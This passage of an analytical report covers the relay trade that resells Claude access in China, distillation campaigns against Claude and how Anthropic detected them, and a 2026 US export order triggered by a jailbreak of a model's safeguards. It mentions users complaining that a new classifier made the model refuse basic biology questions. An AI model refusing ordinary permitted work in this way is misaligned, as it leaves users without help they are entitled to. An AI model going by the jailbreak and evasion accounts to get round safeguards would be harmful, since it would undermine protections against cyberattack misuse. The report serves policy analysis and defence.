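### Why access is so cheap

A relay typically charges one yuan for usage that Anthropic prices at one dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, or 86% off. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90% and says some relays charge as little as 5% of the official price.

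Shared subscriptions explain some of this. Anthropic charges for API access by the amount of text processed, but its subscriptions have a flat monthly price, and a heavy user of the $200 plan gets far more than $200 worth of use at API rates. A relay that splits the plan among several customers and charges them 14 cents per dollar of API-priced use breaks even if they use about $1,430 worth in a month (200 / 0.14). The relay breaks Anthropic's rules, but it can charge this little without stealing anything or cheating its customers.

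Other relays get access at someone else's expense, by collecting the free credit that Anthropic gives new accounts or misusing discounts meant for students and companies. In an investigation summarised by Willison (2026), Matt Lenhard also found resellers sending requests through other companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots, using stolen credit cards, and having banks reverse their card payments. Qian could not establish how much of the supply depends on stolen cards.

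A relay can also cheat its customers. It can charge for an expensive model and send the request to a cheap one, or overstate how much the customer has used. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and TMTPost says an operator can record 10,000 tokens as 20,000 or 30,000 because the customer has no official record to check against. Even an honest relay may cost the customer more, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed for the same account, and the customer loses that discount whenever the relay switches accounts.

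Finally, a relay can sell records of its customers' conversations with the model. Okta, which makes login software, points out that such a reseller can see every prompt. For a programming tool, the records include a company's code, the model's attempts to fix it and the customer's acceptance of an answer. These records are excellent material for training another model. Several Chinese developers have said that resale serves only to attract customers and that the profit comes from the records. Qian could not verify how systematically relays sell them, or to whom, but she found collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on a public site for AI models and data.

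### An audit of resold models

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the German research centre CISPA, examined the published code of papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used commercial models. Twenty-one of these, or 23%, used at least one relay. They then searched for the same relays in other projects, which brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers, most of them by authors in places such as China. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

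They then tested three of the services in depth, comparing eight models on each with the official versions. The worst result was for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The official model answered 83.82% correctly, while the resold versions averaged about 37%.

The study doesn't establish that model swapping caused this drop, though Qian and others have treated the drop as evidence of it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a fingerprint test, in which they asked each model a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. All three resold versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the real one. The relays may have shortened the model's reasoning or answers, or they may have bought access from the same faulty supplier, which would explain why all three scored nearly the same.

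The fingerprint test did find mismatches elsewhere, and 11 of the 24 combinations of model and relay (45.83%) failed it. Two relays that sold GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of a small Chinese open-weight model. But in four of the 11 failures, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which a relay would have little financial reason to supply. These cases look more like careless routing or errors in the test. The other seven matched a weaker or older model, so 29% (seven of 24) is probably the better estimate of profitable swapping in the sample.

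That sample is small and did not include Claude. Quality also varied among the three services. On science and mathematics questions, one scored on average 2.64 percentage points below the official models, and another scored 9.81 points below. A customer who picks a good relay may get roughly what she paid for, but she can't easily tell which relays are good or whether one will later switch models.

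### The price of the real model

The advertised price doesn't account for padded bills or swapped models. If a relay charges *p* for each dollar's worth of tokens it records, records *k* times the true number of tokens, and sends a share *g* of the true number to the promised model, then a dollar's worth of genuine use costs the customer *pk*/*g*. The table applies this formula to a relay that charges 14 cents, using TMTPost's figures for *k* and invented values for *g*.

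| What the relay does | Cost of a dollar's worth of the genuine model |
|---|---|
| Counts honestly and supplies the promised model | $0.14 |
| Doubles the count | $0.28 |
| Doubles the count and swaps the model half the time | $0.56 |
| Triples the count and swaps the model half the time | $0.84 |

This somewhat understates the relay's value, because an answer from a weaker model is still worth something. It also leaves out the prepaid money that customers lose when a relay closes.

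The full API price may be the wrong comparison. A programmer in Toronto who gets $1,430 worth of use from a $200 subscription also pays 14 cents on the dollar. The customer of an honest relay gets no discount compared with her, and the customer of a dishonest one may pay two to six times as much. Researchers could treat a mark-up on goods traded with Russia as a rough sign of enforcement, but a relay's price is much harder to interpret because a stolen card or the value of the customer's own data may subsidize it.

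The loss of privacy also matters more to some customers than to others. A student may not care who reads a homework problem, but a chip designer or a bank can't sensibly send confidential code to an anonymous stranger, even if the service is free. Relays therefore seem to weaken the restriction most for people whose prompts aren't confidential, and least for established companies that follow their own security rules.

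### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using relays and false accounts to distill Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 accounts. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates that campaign from 22 April to 5 June.

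| Laboratory | Exchanges | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | hundreds | tool use, programming, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | programming, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | not given |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises the report's distillation cases and puts one operation linked to Alibaba at 151 million exchanges. This is more than five times the June figure, perhaps because the newer figure covers a longer period. Other American developers have also complained of distillation. Google reported an attack that used 100,000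 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

The Alibaba campaign in the table lasted 45 days, so its 25,000 accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each. An ordinary programmer can easily send that many in a morning. A per-account usage limit strict enough to stop this campaign would also have stopped many paying customers.

### How Anthropic found the campaigns

Location checks didn't help much, because the accounts appeared to belong to permitted customers. Anthropic says one relay network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Other accounts reached Claude through cloud companies.

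The accounts looked suspicious only when Anthropic compared them with each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. One request for expert data analysis is normal, but tens of thousands of slight variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Some requests were for Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer. Few ordinary customers need this in bulk, but it is useful for teaching another model to reason.

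Anthropic used request metadata to identify the laboratory behind each campaign. It says it traced requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. A laboratory that kept its employees' details out of its requests would be harder to identify, so the published cases may overrepresent careless laboratories.

Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. The discovery was relatively early but still came too late to prevent much of the copying, since MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic published its count. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, so in one undetected day a laboratory running a campaign of that size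 can collect over four times as many answers as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in total.

In a joint advisory in early September 2026, three US security agencies recommended similar methods to other developers (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They advised looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. They also advised developers to share their findings, since a laboratory may divide its requests among several companies.

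The advisory also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less. The advantage over closing accounts is that an operator who loses an account knows to replace it, whereas one who receives slightly worse answers may not notice. But a permitted customer whom the developer wrongly suspects may not notice either. A hospital could appeal if its account were closed, but it wouldn't know to appeal if it were getting deliberately worse answers.

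Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If so, the effect is much larger than any shown for account bans. Applied to the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case, it would leave between 288,000 and 2.9 million. Even the lower number is nearly twice DeepSeek's reported total, so whether the remaining exchanges matter depends on how much a lab can learn from each one. Anthropic also can't directly measure harvesting that it fails to detect.

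### How much did distillation help?

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The joint advisory goes further, calling distillation the core of their strategy. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "slander", according to 4o4-ai, citing Ars Technica.

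The public evidence that laboratories collected Claude's answers is stronger than the evidence that they owe their success to those answers. Anthropic's February announcement gives totals and describes how the company identified the laboratories, but it doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Even accurate totals would not show how much Claude's answers improved the laboratories' models.

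The advisory's lists of distilled models also contain questionable entries. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after the original R1. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but not within the period the advisory gives. For Moonshot, the agencies list an open-weight OpenAI model, which the company could have downloaded. These details don't disprove the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly.

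The size of the campaigns can support either side of the argument over how much distillation helped. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions that laboratories use in a model's basic training. This suggests that distillation was at most a small help. But laboratories use far less data to refine a model after its basic training, and the quality of that data matters a great deal. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, according to Anthropic. A grade can steer another model's training even though it may be only a few tokens long.

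A fair test would train the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the two versions. Only the laboratories could run it on their own models, and they have no incentive to publish the results. Anthropic also has an interest, because it supports US export controls on chips. It says distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are by letting restricted laboratories seem more innovative. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, a laboratory that copies answers can save some research and computing but still needs those chips.

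### A mass market or a state campaign?

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Qian argues that the memo and Anthropic's February announcement are both wrong about what those accounts are for. In her view, relays exist because many people in China want good, cheap AI tools, and the laboratories are only some of the relays' customers.

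Anthropic's own evidence partly supports her. The network with 20,000 accounts carried requests from other customers as well as from the laboratories. The joint advisory says that MiniMax both distilled Claude Code and used it for ordinary software development. Counting every relay account as part of a state campaign will therefore greatly overestimate the campaign's size.

The most plausible reading is that companies ran deliberate copying campaigns through a mass market that mostly serves other people. MiniMax's sudden switch to a new Claude model looks like one organisation's decision rather than the combined habits of thousands of programmers. Neither the switch nor the advisory's phrase about government awareness shows that the Chinese state directed the copying.

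Resellers may also supply data for distillation, which would make enforcement harder. Qian suspected that relays sell their customers' conversations to model developers but could not confirm it. Her suspicion has since gained some support. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic said in its September report that it had found laboratories buying transcripts from resellers. A laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't have to send Claude any requests itself. The requests come from programmers working on real problems, so they lack the repetition that exposed the earlier campaigns. The laboratory gets less precisely targeted data than it could by querying Claude itself, but Anthropic is much less likely to see who ends up with it.

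Relays also make other dangers harder to stop. Anthropic normally responds to misuse by identifying who is responsible and closing the account, but someone who sent a dangerous request through a relay can continue through another account. Qian points out that a terrorist could use a relay to hide in the same way as a student in Chengdu. Demand from students and programmers keeps relays in business, so they remain available to the few dangerous users.

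Feldman argues that the US government has the tools to pursue the resellers, but Uren expects any restriction short of a near-total ban to have a limited effect, because the trade is profitable and the people in it adapt. He thinks pressure on particular laboratories is more promising. Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States, which gives American regulators some power over it that they don't have over an anonymous relay. But in June 2026, according to Reuters, the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

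### Chinese police and the relays

Chinese rules require public AI services to pass a security assessment and register, and relays generally do neither. The South China Morning Post reported that regulators punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 for offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT and similar services. But Qian judged in 2026 that Beijing was not especially motivated to stop Chinese programmers from using American models.

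That seemed to change within weeks. In May 2026, Shanghai police detained Guapi, the operator who had quit his job, and held him for 37 days. TMTPost reports that he was out on bail by August and expected a conviction for illegally obtaining access to models. A Ze closed his online shop and all his social media accounts after police took away another operator.

On 8 June, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about relays. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry was worried about privacy breaches and illicit trade in data. An English translation of the warning, the Ministry of State Security's *AI Transfer Stations*, also mentions weak security and relays that lack the qualifications to operate. Beijing and Anthropic thus both want fewer relays, but Beijing is concerned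 about what happens to Chinese users' data, while Anthropic is concerned about who receives Claude's answers.

People in the trade roughly estimate that 60 to 70% of the relays that could be found online disappeared in the three months after May. The police crackdown can't explain all of this, because relays rarely last long. A TMTPost column mentions a security team that revisited a group of relay sites after six months and found that over 70% no longer opened. If the same share of the remaining sites closed each month, about 45% would have gone after three months (1 − √0.3 ≈ 0.45). On these figures, the crackdown may have closed another 15 to 25% of relays. This estimate is uncertain because the column doesn't say when the team did its survey, and many operators return under a new web address.

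Team Cymru's measurements suggest that much of the trade survived. In late August, three months after Guapi's arrest, thousands of addresses in China and Hong Kong were still sending data to the 304 relays Team Cymru watched. Chinese police can arrest operators whom American authorities can't reach, which probably deters people like A Ze, who sell openly under a traceable name. Arrests protect customers less. Guapi wrote in his closing notice that he had repaid his illegal earnings, still faced fines, and had no money left to refund customers' balances.

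## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two models

Anthropic's own rules depend on where its customers are and who owns or employs them. In June 2026, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic had no quick way to sort customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone for about 18 days.

### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

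On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing security holes. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against helping hackers.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called too. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat.

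The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), later told a House committee that the decision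 rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

The published technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Amazon's method produced working attack code for only one security hole, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. Anthropic ran the tests and chose to show Moussouris the report, so neither the results nor her opinion is independent evidence. However, more than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company.

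Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, so most of the people the order newly excluded were in other countries, many of them US allies, or were foreigners living in the United States.

### A private letter and the "deemed export" rule

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said other departments don't necessarily review such letters as they do licence applications. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad.

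Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before.

The letter could cover people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. For example, if a chipmaker shows a German engineer a controlled design in its Texas office, it has exported the design to Germany.

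BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempts US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people with asylum. Tourists, foreign students and workers on temporary visas count as foreign nationals. Some news outlets wrongly reported that the June order barred green-card holders.

The main legal objection is that using a model doesn't release its technology, because the user never receives its parameters or source code. BIS's earlier advice on cloud services and the pending Remote Access Security Act both support this view.

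The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the law doesn't treat handing over object code as a release of the source. Arguably, the possibility of distillation shouldn't change the status of a model's answers either.

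A better argument for the government is that some answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. But this would justify controlling only those answers, not other output such as a summary of a contract, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

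The order's scope also fits its stated reason poorly. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

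On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the notice procedure that the 2018 act requires before the government classifies a technology as emerging (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later.

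### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, covered any foreign national and came with a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic therefore couldn't accept even a small amount of prohibited access, although it can when enforcing its own terms.

Suppose a service has 100 million users and 60 million of them are foreign nationals. A check that catches 99.9% of the foreign nationals would still let in 60,000. To expect less than one violation, the service would need a check that misses fewer than one in 60 million, and no identity check comes close to that.

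A bank that enforces sanctions can serve people by default and look for the few it must refuse. The June order barred most of the world's population, so Anthropic could safely serve only people it had confirmed were permitted. On the evening of 12 June it had not confirmed this for anyone, so it did not provide the two models to any users.

Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough to comply, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. If 20 million people used Fable 5 from American IP addresses and 5% of them were tourists, foreign students or visa workers, a million prohibited users would still have had access.

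Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company may build a model into internal tools, automated agents and products, so its foreign employees and contractors can use the model without logging in to Claude. Only the company can find out who is behind each request. American employers already record whether new employees are citizens, permanent residents or foreigners with permission to work, so many could have sorted their staff within a few weeks, but not in an evening.

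The shutdown stopped all targeted use of these two models, including any through relays, which no other restriction in these cases did, but it also blocked every permitted user.

### Nationality, residence and location

A government that wanted to limit a model to Americans could define them by nationality, where they live or where they are when they connect. The table applies each test separately and uses BIS's definition of a foreign person for nationality.

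| User | Nationality test | Residence test | Location test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in Berlin | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| US citizen on holiday in Paris | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| German student living in Boston | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| British tourist in New York | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Engineer in Hangzhou, a Chinese citizen, on a VPN | excluded | excluded | allowed if the VPN goes undetected |

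The order may have combined two of these tests. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence for exports "to all destinations worldwide" as well as to all foreign persons. Read literally, that wording would exclude the two Americans in Europe, although Anthropic mentioned only foreign nationals when it described the order.

A location test requires the least from users, because the provider can look up their network addresses. For a residence test, a user might supply a lease, a tax record or a residence permit. These documents reveal more about the user, but they stay valid for months or years.

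Nationality is hardest to prove under the American definition. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* notes that driving licences in most states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. A US passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans don't have one, and someone with a foreign passport may still be permitted because they have a green card or asylum. A provider that checked only passports would therefore exclude many permitted users, while checking immigration papers as well would mean collecting some of the most sensitive documents a person has.

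An order that covered only a few nationalities would also raise the problem of how to classify people who have held more than one. BIS normally goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the State Department's rules for military technology, by contrast, count every citizenship a person has ever held. A woman born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian under BIS's rules, but as both Chinese and Canadian under the State Department's. BIS's *Deemed exports* says the agency considers family, professional, financial and employment ties in unclear cases. A model provider can't examine those ties for millions of accounts the way BIS can for one engineer at a chip company.

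Nationality is also a poor guide to the danger Lutnick described. A nationality test excludes a Canadian hospital's security staff but allows an American who lends his identity to a foreign worker, as Vong did.

### Did Anthropic prepare a citizenship check?

Some websites falsely reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with identity checks and blocks based on nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions retracted its story on 22 June in *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026). Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended that day.

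The rumour was plausible because Anthropic had just changed its privacy policy to say it might ask users for identity documents. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested the company might be preparing to bring back the two models.

The timing and terms of the policy make this unlikely. Anthropic updated it on 8 June, four days before the order, and had begun identity checks in April. The new clause didn't apply to business subscriptions, which would have left a large gap in any citizenship check, and Anthropic also accepted driving licences. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the change was unrelated to Fable or Mythos. The company could probably have adapted its system to read passports, but there is no public evidence that it built or planned a citizenship check, and Fable 5 became available again without one.

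### An approved list for Mythos 5

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex named more than 100 organisations, including major companies and government agencies.

With an approved list, the provider now only has to recognise about a hundred known customers, and it refuses everyone else by default. Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check nationality.

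The provider relies instead on each organisation to control its own staff. This is reasonable for a bank or power company, which already limits who can use its most sensitive systems, but it wouldn't stop a North Korean worker whom an approved organisation had unknowingly hired.

An approved list reaches very few people. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions, and no government could vet that many. If vetting each customer takes ten hours of staff time, vetting 100 organisations would take 1,000 hours. Vetting a million small businesses would take ten million hours, or a year's work for about 5,000 people. Officials would naturally start with large institutions and leave out independent researchers and small foreign hospitals, even if they had good reasons to look for security holes.

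It also gives the government wide discretion. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait, and European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington. The US government had worried that one earlier partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China, so even a short list requires some vetting of its members.

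For a model with few safeguards, these drawbacks may be justified. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Mike Britton, an executive at the security company Abnormal AI, said that releasing Mythos to a vetted group was the right approach. Limiting access this way makes much less sense for a general-purpose product like Fable 5, which most people use for work unrelated to hacking.

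### What ended the order

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

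Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards for future releases. The department's own researchers apparently thought well of the old safeguards too, so these promises may have mattered as much as the classifier. Neither the promises nor the classifier gave Anthropic a better way to determine users' locations or citizenship.

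The government thus accepted a filter that might fail in up to 1% of cases against a known technique, whereas the order had not allowed a nationality check with the same failure rate. Some filter failures are tolerable because the filter screens requests. Most foreigners who use Fable 5 never ask for anything dangerous, so letting them in does no harm, and an American who asks for attack code gets the same refusal as anyone else.

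Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. But Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a programmer whose request is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer to that request and keeps her account.

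Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Unless Anthropic has since found a way to check nationality, a second order with the same terms would probably shut everyone out again.

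## Where blocked users go: open-weight models and other substitutes

A user blocked by a provider can get around the block, switch to another model or do without one. In 2023 few people had an alternative comparable to ChatGPT, so two early studies of blocked users mostly measured evasion. By late 2026, someone in Moscow or Chengdu could use an open-weight model only a few months behind the best American ones.

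### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. The ban lasted until 28 April. Economists could treat it as a natural experiment because nobody had time to prepare and neighbouring countries kept their access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public GitHub activity of 1,786 programmers in Italy with that of 6,407 in Austria and France. The main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of software for others to download. Among programmers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% published one on a given day. In the first two working days of the ban, the rate for Italians in this group fell by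 1.2 percentage points relative to the others, or about half.

This estimate is fragile. Only about 960 of the Italians named an organisation, so the fall amounts to about 23 releases, counting at most one per person per day. The margin of error runs from a drop of roughly 9% to roughly 91%. Three broader measures of programming activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure among programmers who named no organisation. The effect on releases also disappeared over the next three working days.

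Many Italians were evidently looking for ways to regain access. On the first working day, searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index of search interest than the pattern in other EU countries predicted, then fell back over the next three days. Use of the harder-to-block version of an anonymity network rose by about 10% that week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers lost two days finding workarounds and then carried on as before. The timing fits, but the data don't show who regained access. Some programmers may have postponed a release until Wednesday or finished it without ChatGPT.

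Italy's ban was also fairly easy to evade. Many Italians already had accounts, so they mainly needed to appear to be in another country. A new user in China also needed a phone number from a permitted country.

### ChatGPT in Chinese scientific papers

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) used this pattern to estimate how many scientists had ChatGPT polish their writing. They asked ChatGPT to improve thousands of abstracts written before it existed, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. It flagged between 2% and 4.5% of the abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, which is roughly its false-positive rate.

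By August 2023, a detector of AI-written text flagged about 22% of abstracts from China and 11% of those from countries where OpenAI allowed ChatGPT. The first major Chinese rival, Baidu's Ernie Bot, didn't open to the general public until the end of that month, and Google's chatbot had much the same geographic restrictions as OpenAI's. Most of the scientists in China whose abstracts were flagged had therefore probably got around the block, or knew somebody who had.

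In the ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, papers whose authors all lacked legal access were no more likely than other papers to show signs of its use. Over the whole period to March 2024, their rate was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in computing, physics and related fields. One possible reason for the delay is that the market in borrowed accounts and foreign phone numbers needed a few months to develop.

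Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science. They show that a great many Chinese scientists got around it, but they can't rule out that it stopped others. Scientists who have to publish in a foreign language have more use for a tool that polishes English, so Chinese scientists might have used ChatGPT even more without the restriction. If 40% of Chinese abstracts would otherwise have gone through ChatGPT, a rate of 22% would mean that the restriction stopped almost half of the use.

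They tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was again about 2 points higher where OpenAI didn't allow it. This helps, but over 80% of the papers from countries without access came from China, so the test is close to comparing China with its neighbours. Scientists in China may need more help with English than those in South Korea, for example.

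Polishing an abstract also takes only one short request. A scientist can send it from a friend's account or ask a colleague abroad to send it. Neither option would help much if a company wants to build a model into its product, so the results for scientists may not apply to businesses.

### OpenAI's block on API traffic from China

Businesses of that kind mostly use the API. On 9 July 2024, OpenAI began further measures to block users in unsupported territories, because it kept detecting API traffic from China. The latest papers that Bao and colleagues examined date from four months earlier, so they contain no evidence about the effect of these measures.

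By then, companies in China could legally use models from Baidu and other domestic suppliers, which had a strong incentive to recruit OpenAI's former customers. Switching between APIs can be technically simple, because some suppliers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried a new model from Moonshot AI using a tool built for such services, and had to enter little more than a new address, a key and the model's name. A business would also have to check that instructions it had refined for one model still worked on another, which could take much longer.

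The substitutes were weaker in 2024 than they are now. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* averages each model's results on four tests. By that measure, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 came out in December. A customer who lost access to GPT-4o in July and switched to an open-weight model would have had to use a weaker model for about five months.

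It is hard to say how many customers made that move. Some presumably kept using OpenAI's models through a relay or a foreign subsidiary and had good reason not to disclose it.

### DeepSeek's share in excluded countries

The best-known figures on substitution come from Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimates that DeepSeek's use was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, none of which are on the American companies' lists. The table takes Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share from Euronews (2026) and from *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, as carried by ClickOrlando (2026) and Ground News, and adds later figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last column shows how much the share of people using any AI tool grew between the first half of 2025 and the first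 quarter of 2026.

| Place | DeepSeek's market share | Growth in AI use |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | not among the 15 fastest |
| Belarus | 56% | 27.6% |
| Cuba | 49% | not among the 15 fastest |
| Russia | 43% | 24.6% |
| Iran | 23–25% (a range that also covers Syria) | 31.4% |

Microsoft has only a partial view of this market. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft measures AI use by taking anonymised data it collects and adjusting for how many people have a device and how much they use phones. If the DeepSeek shares come from the same data, they depend on rough estimates wherever most people go online by phone. They would also miss a company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, and they might assign a Russian who uses ChatGPT through a VPN to the wrong country, depending on how Microsoft locates devices. Microsoft also sells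 access to American models that compete with DeepSeek's.

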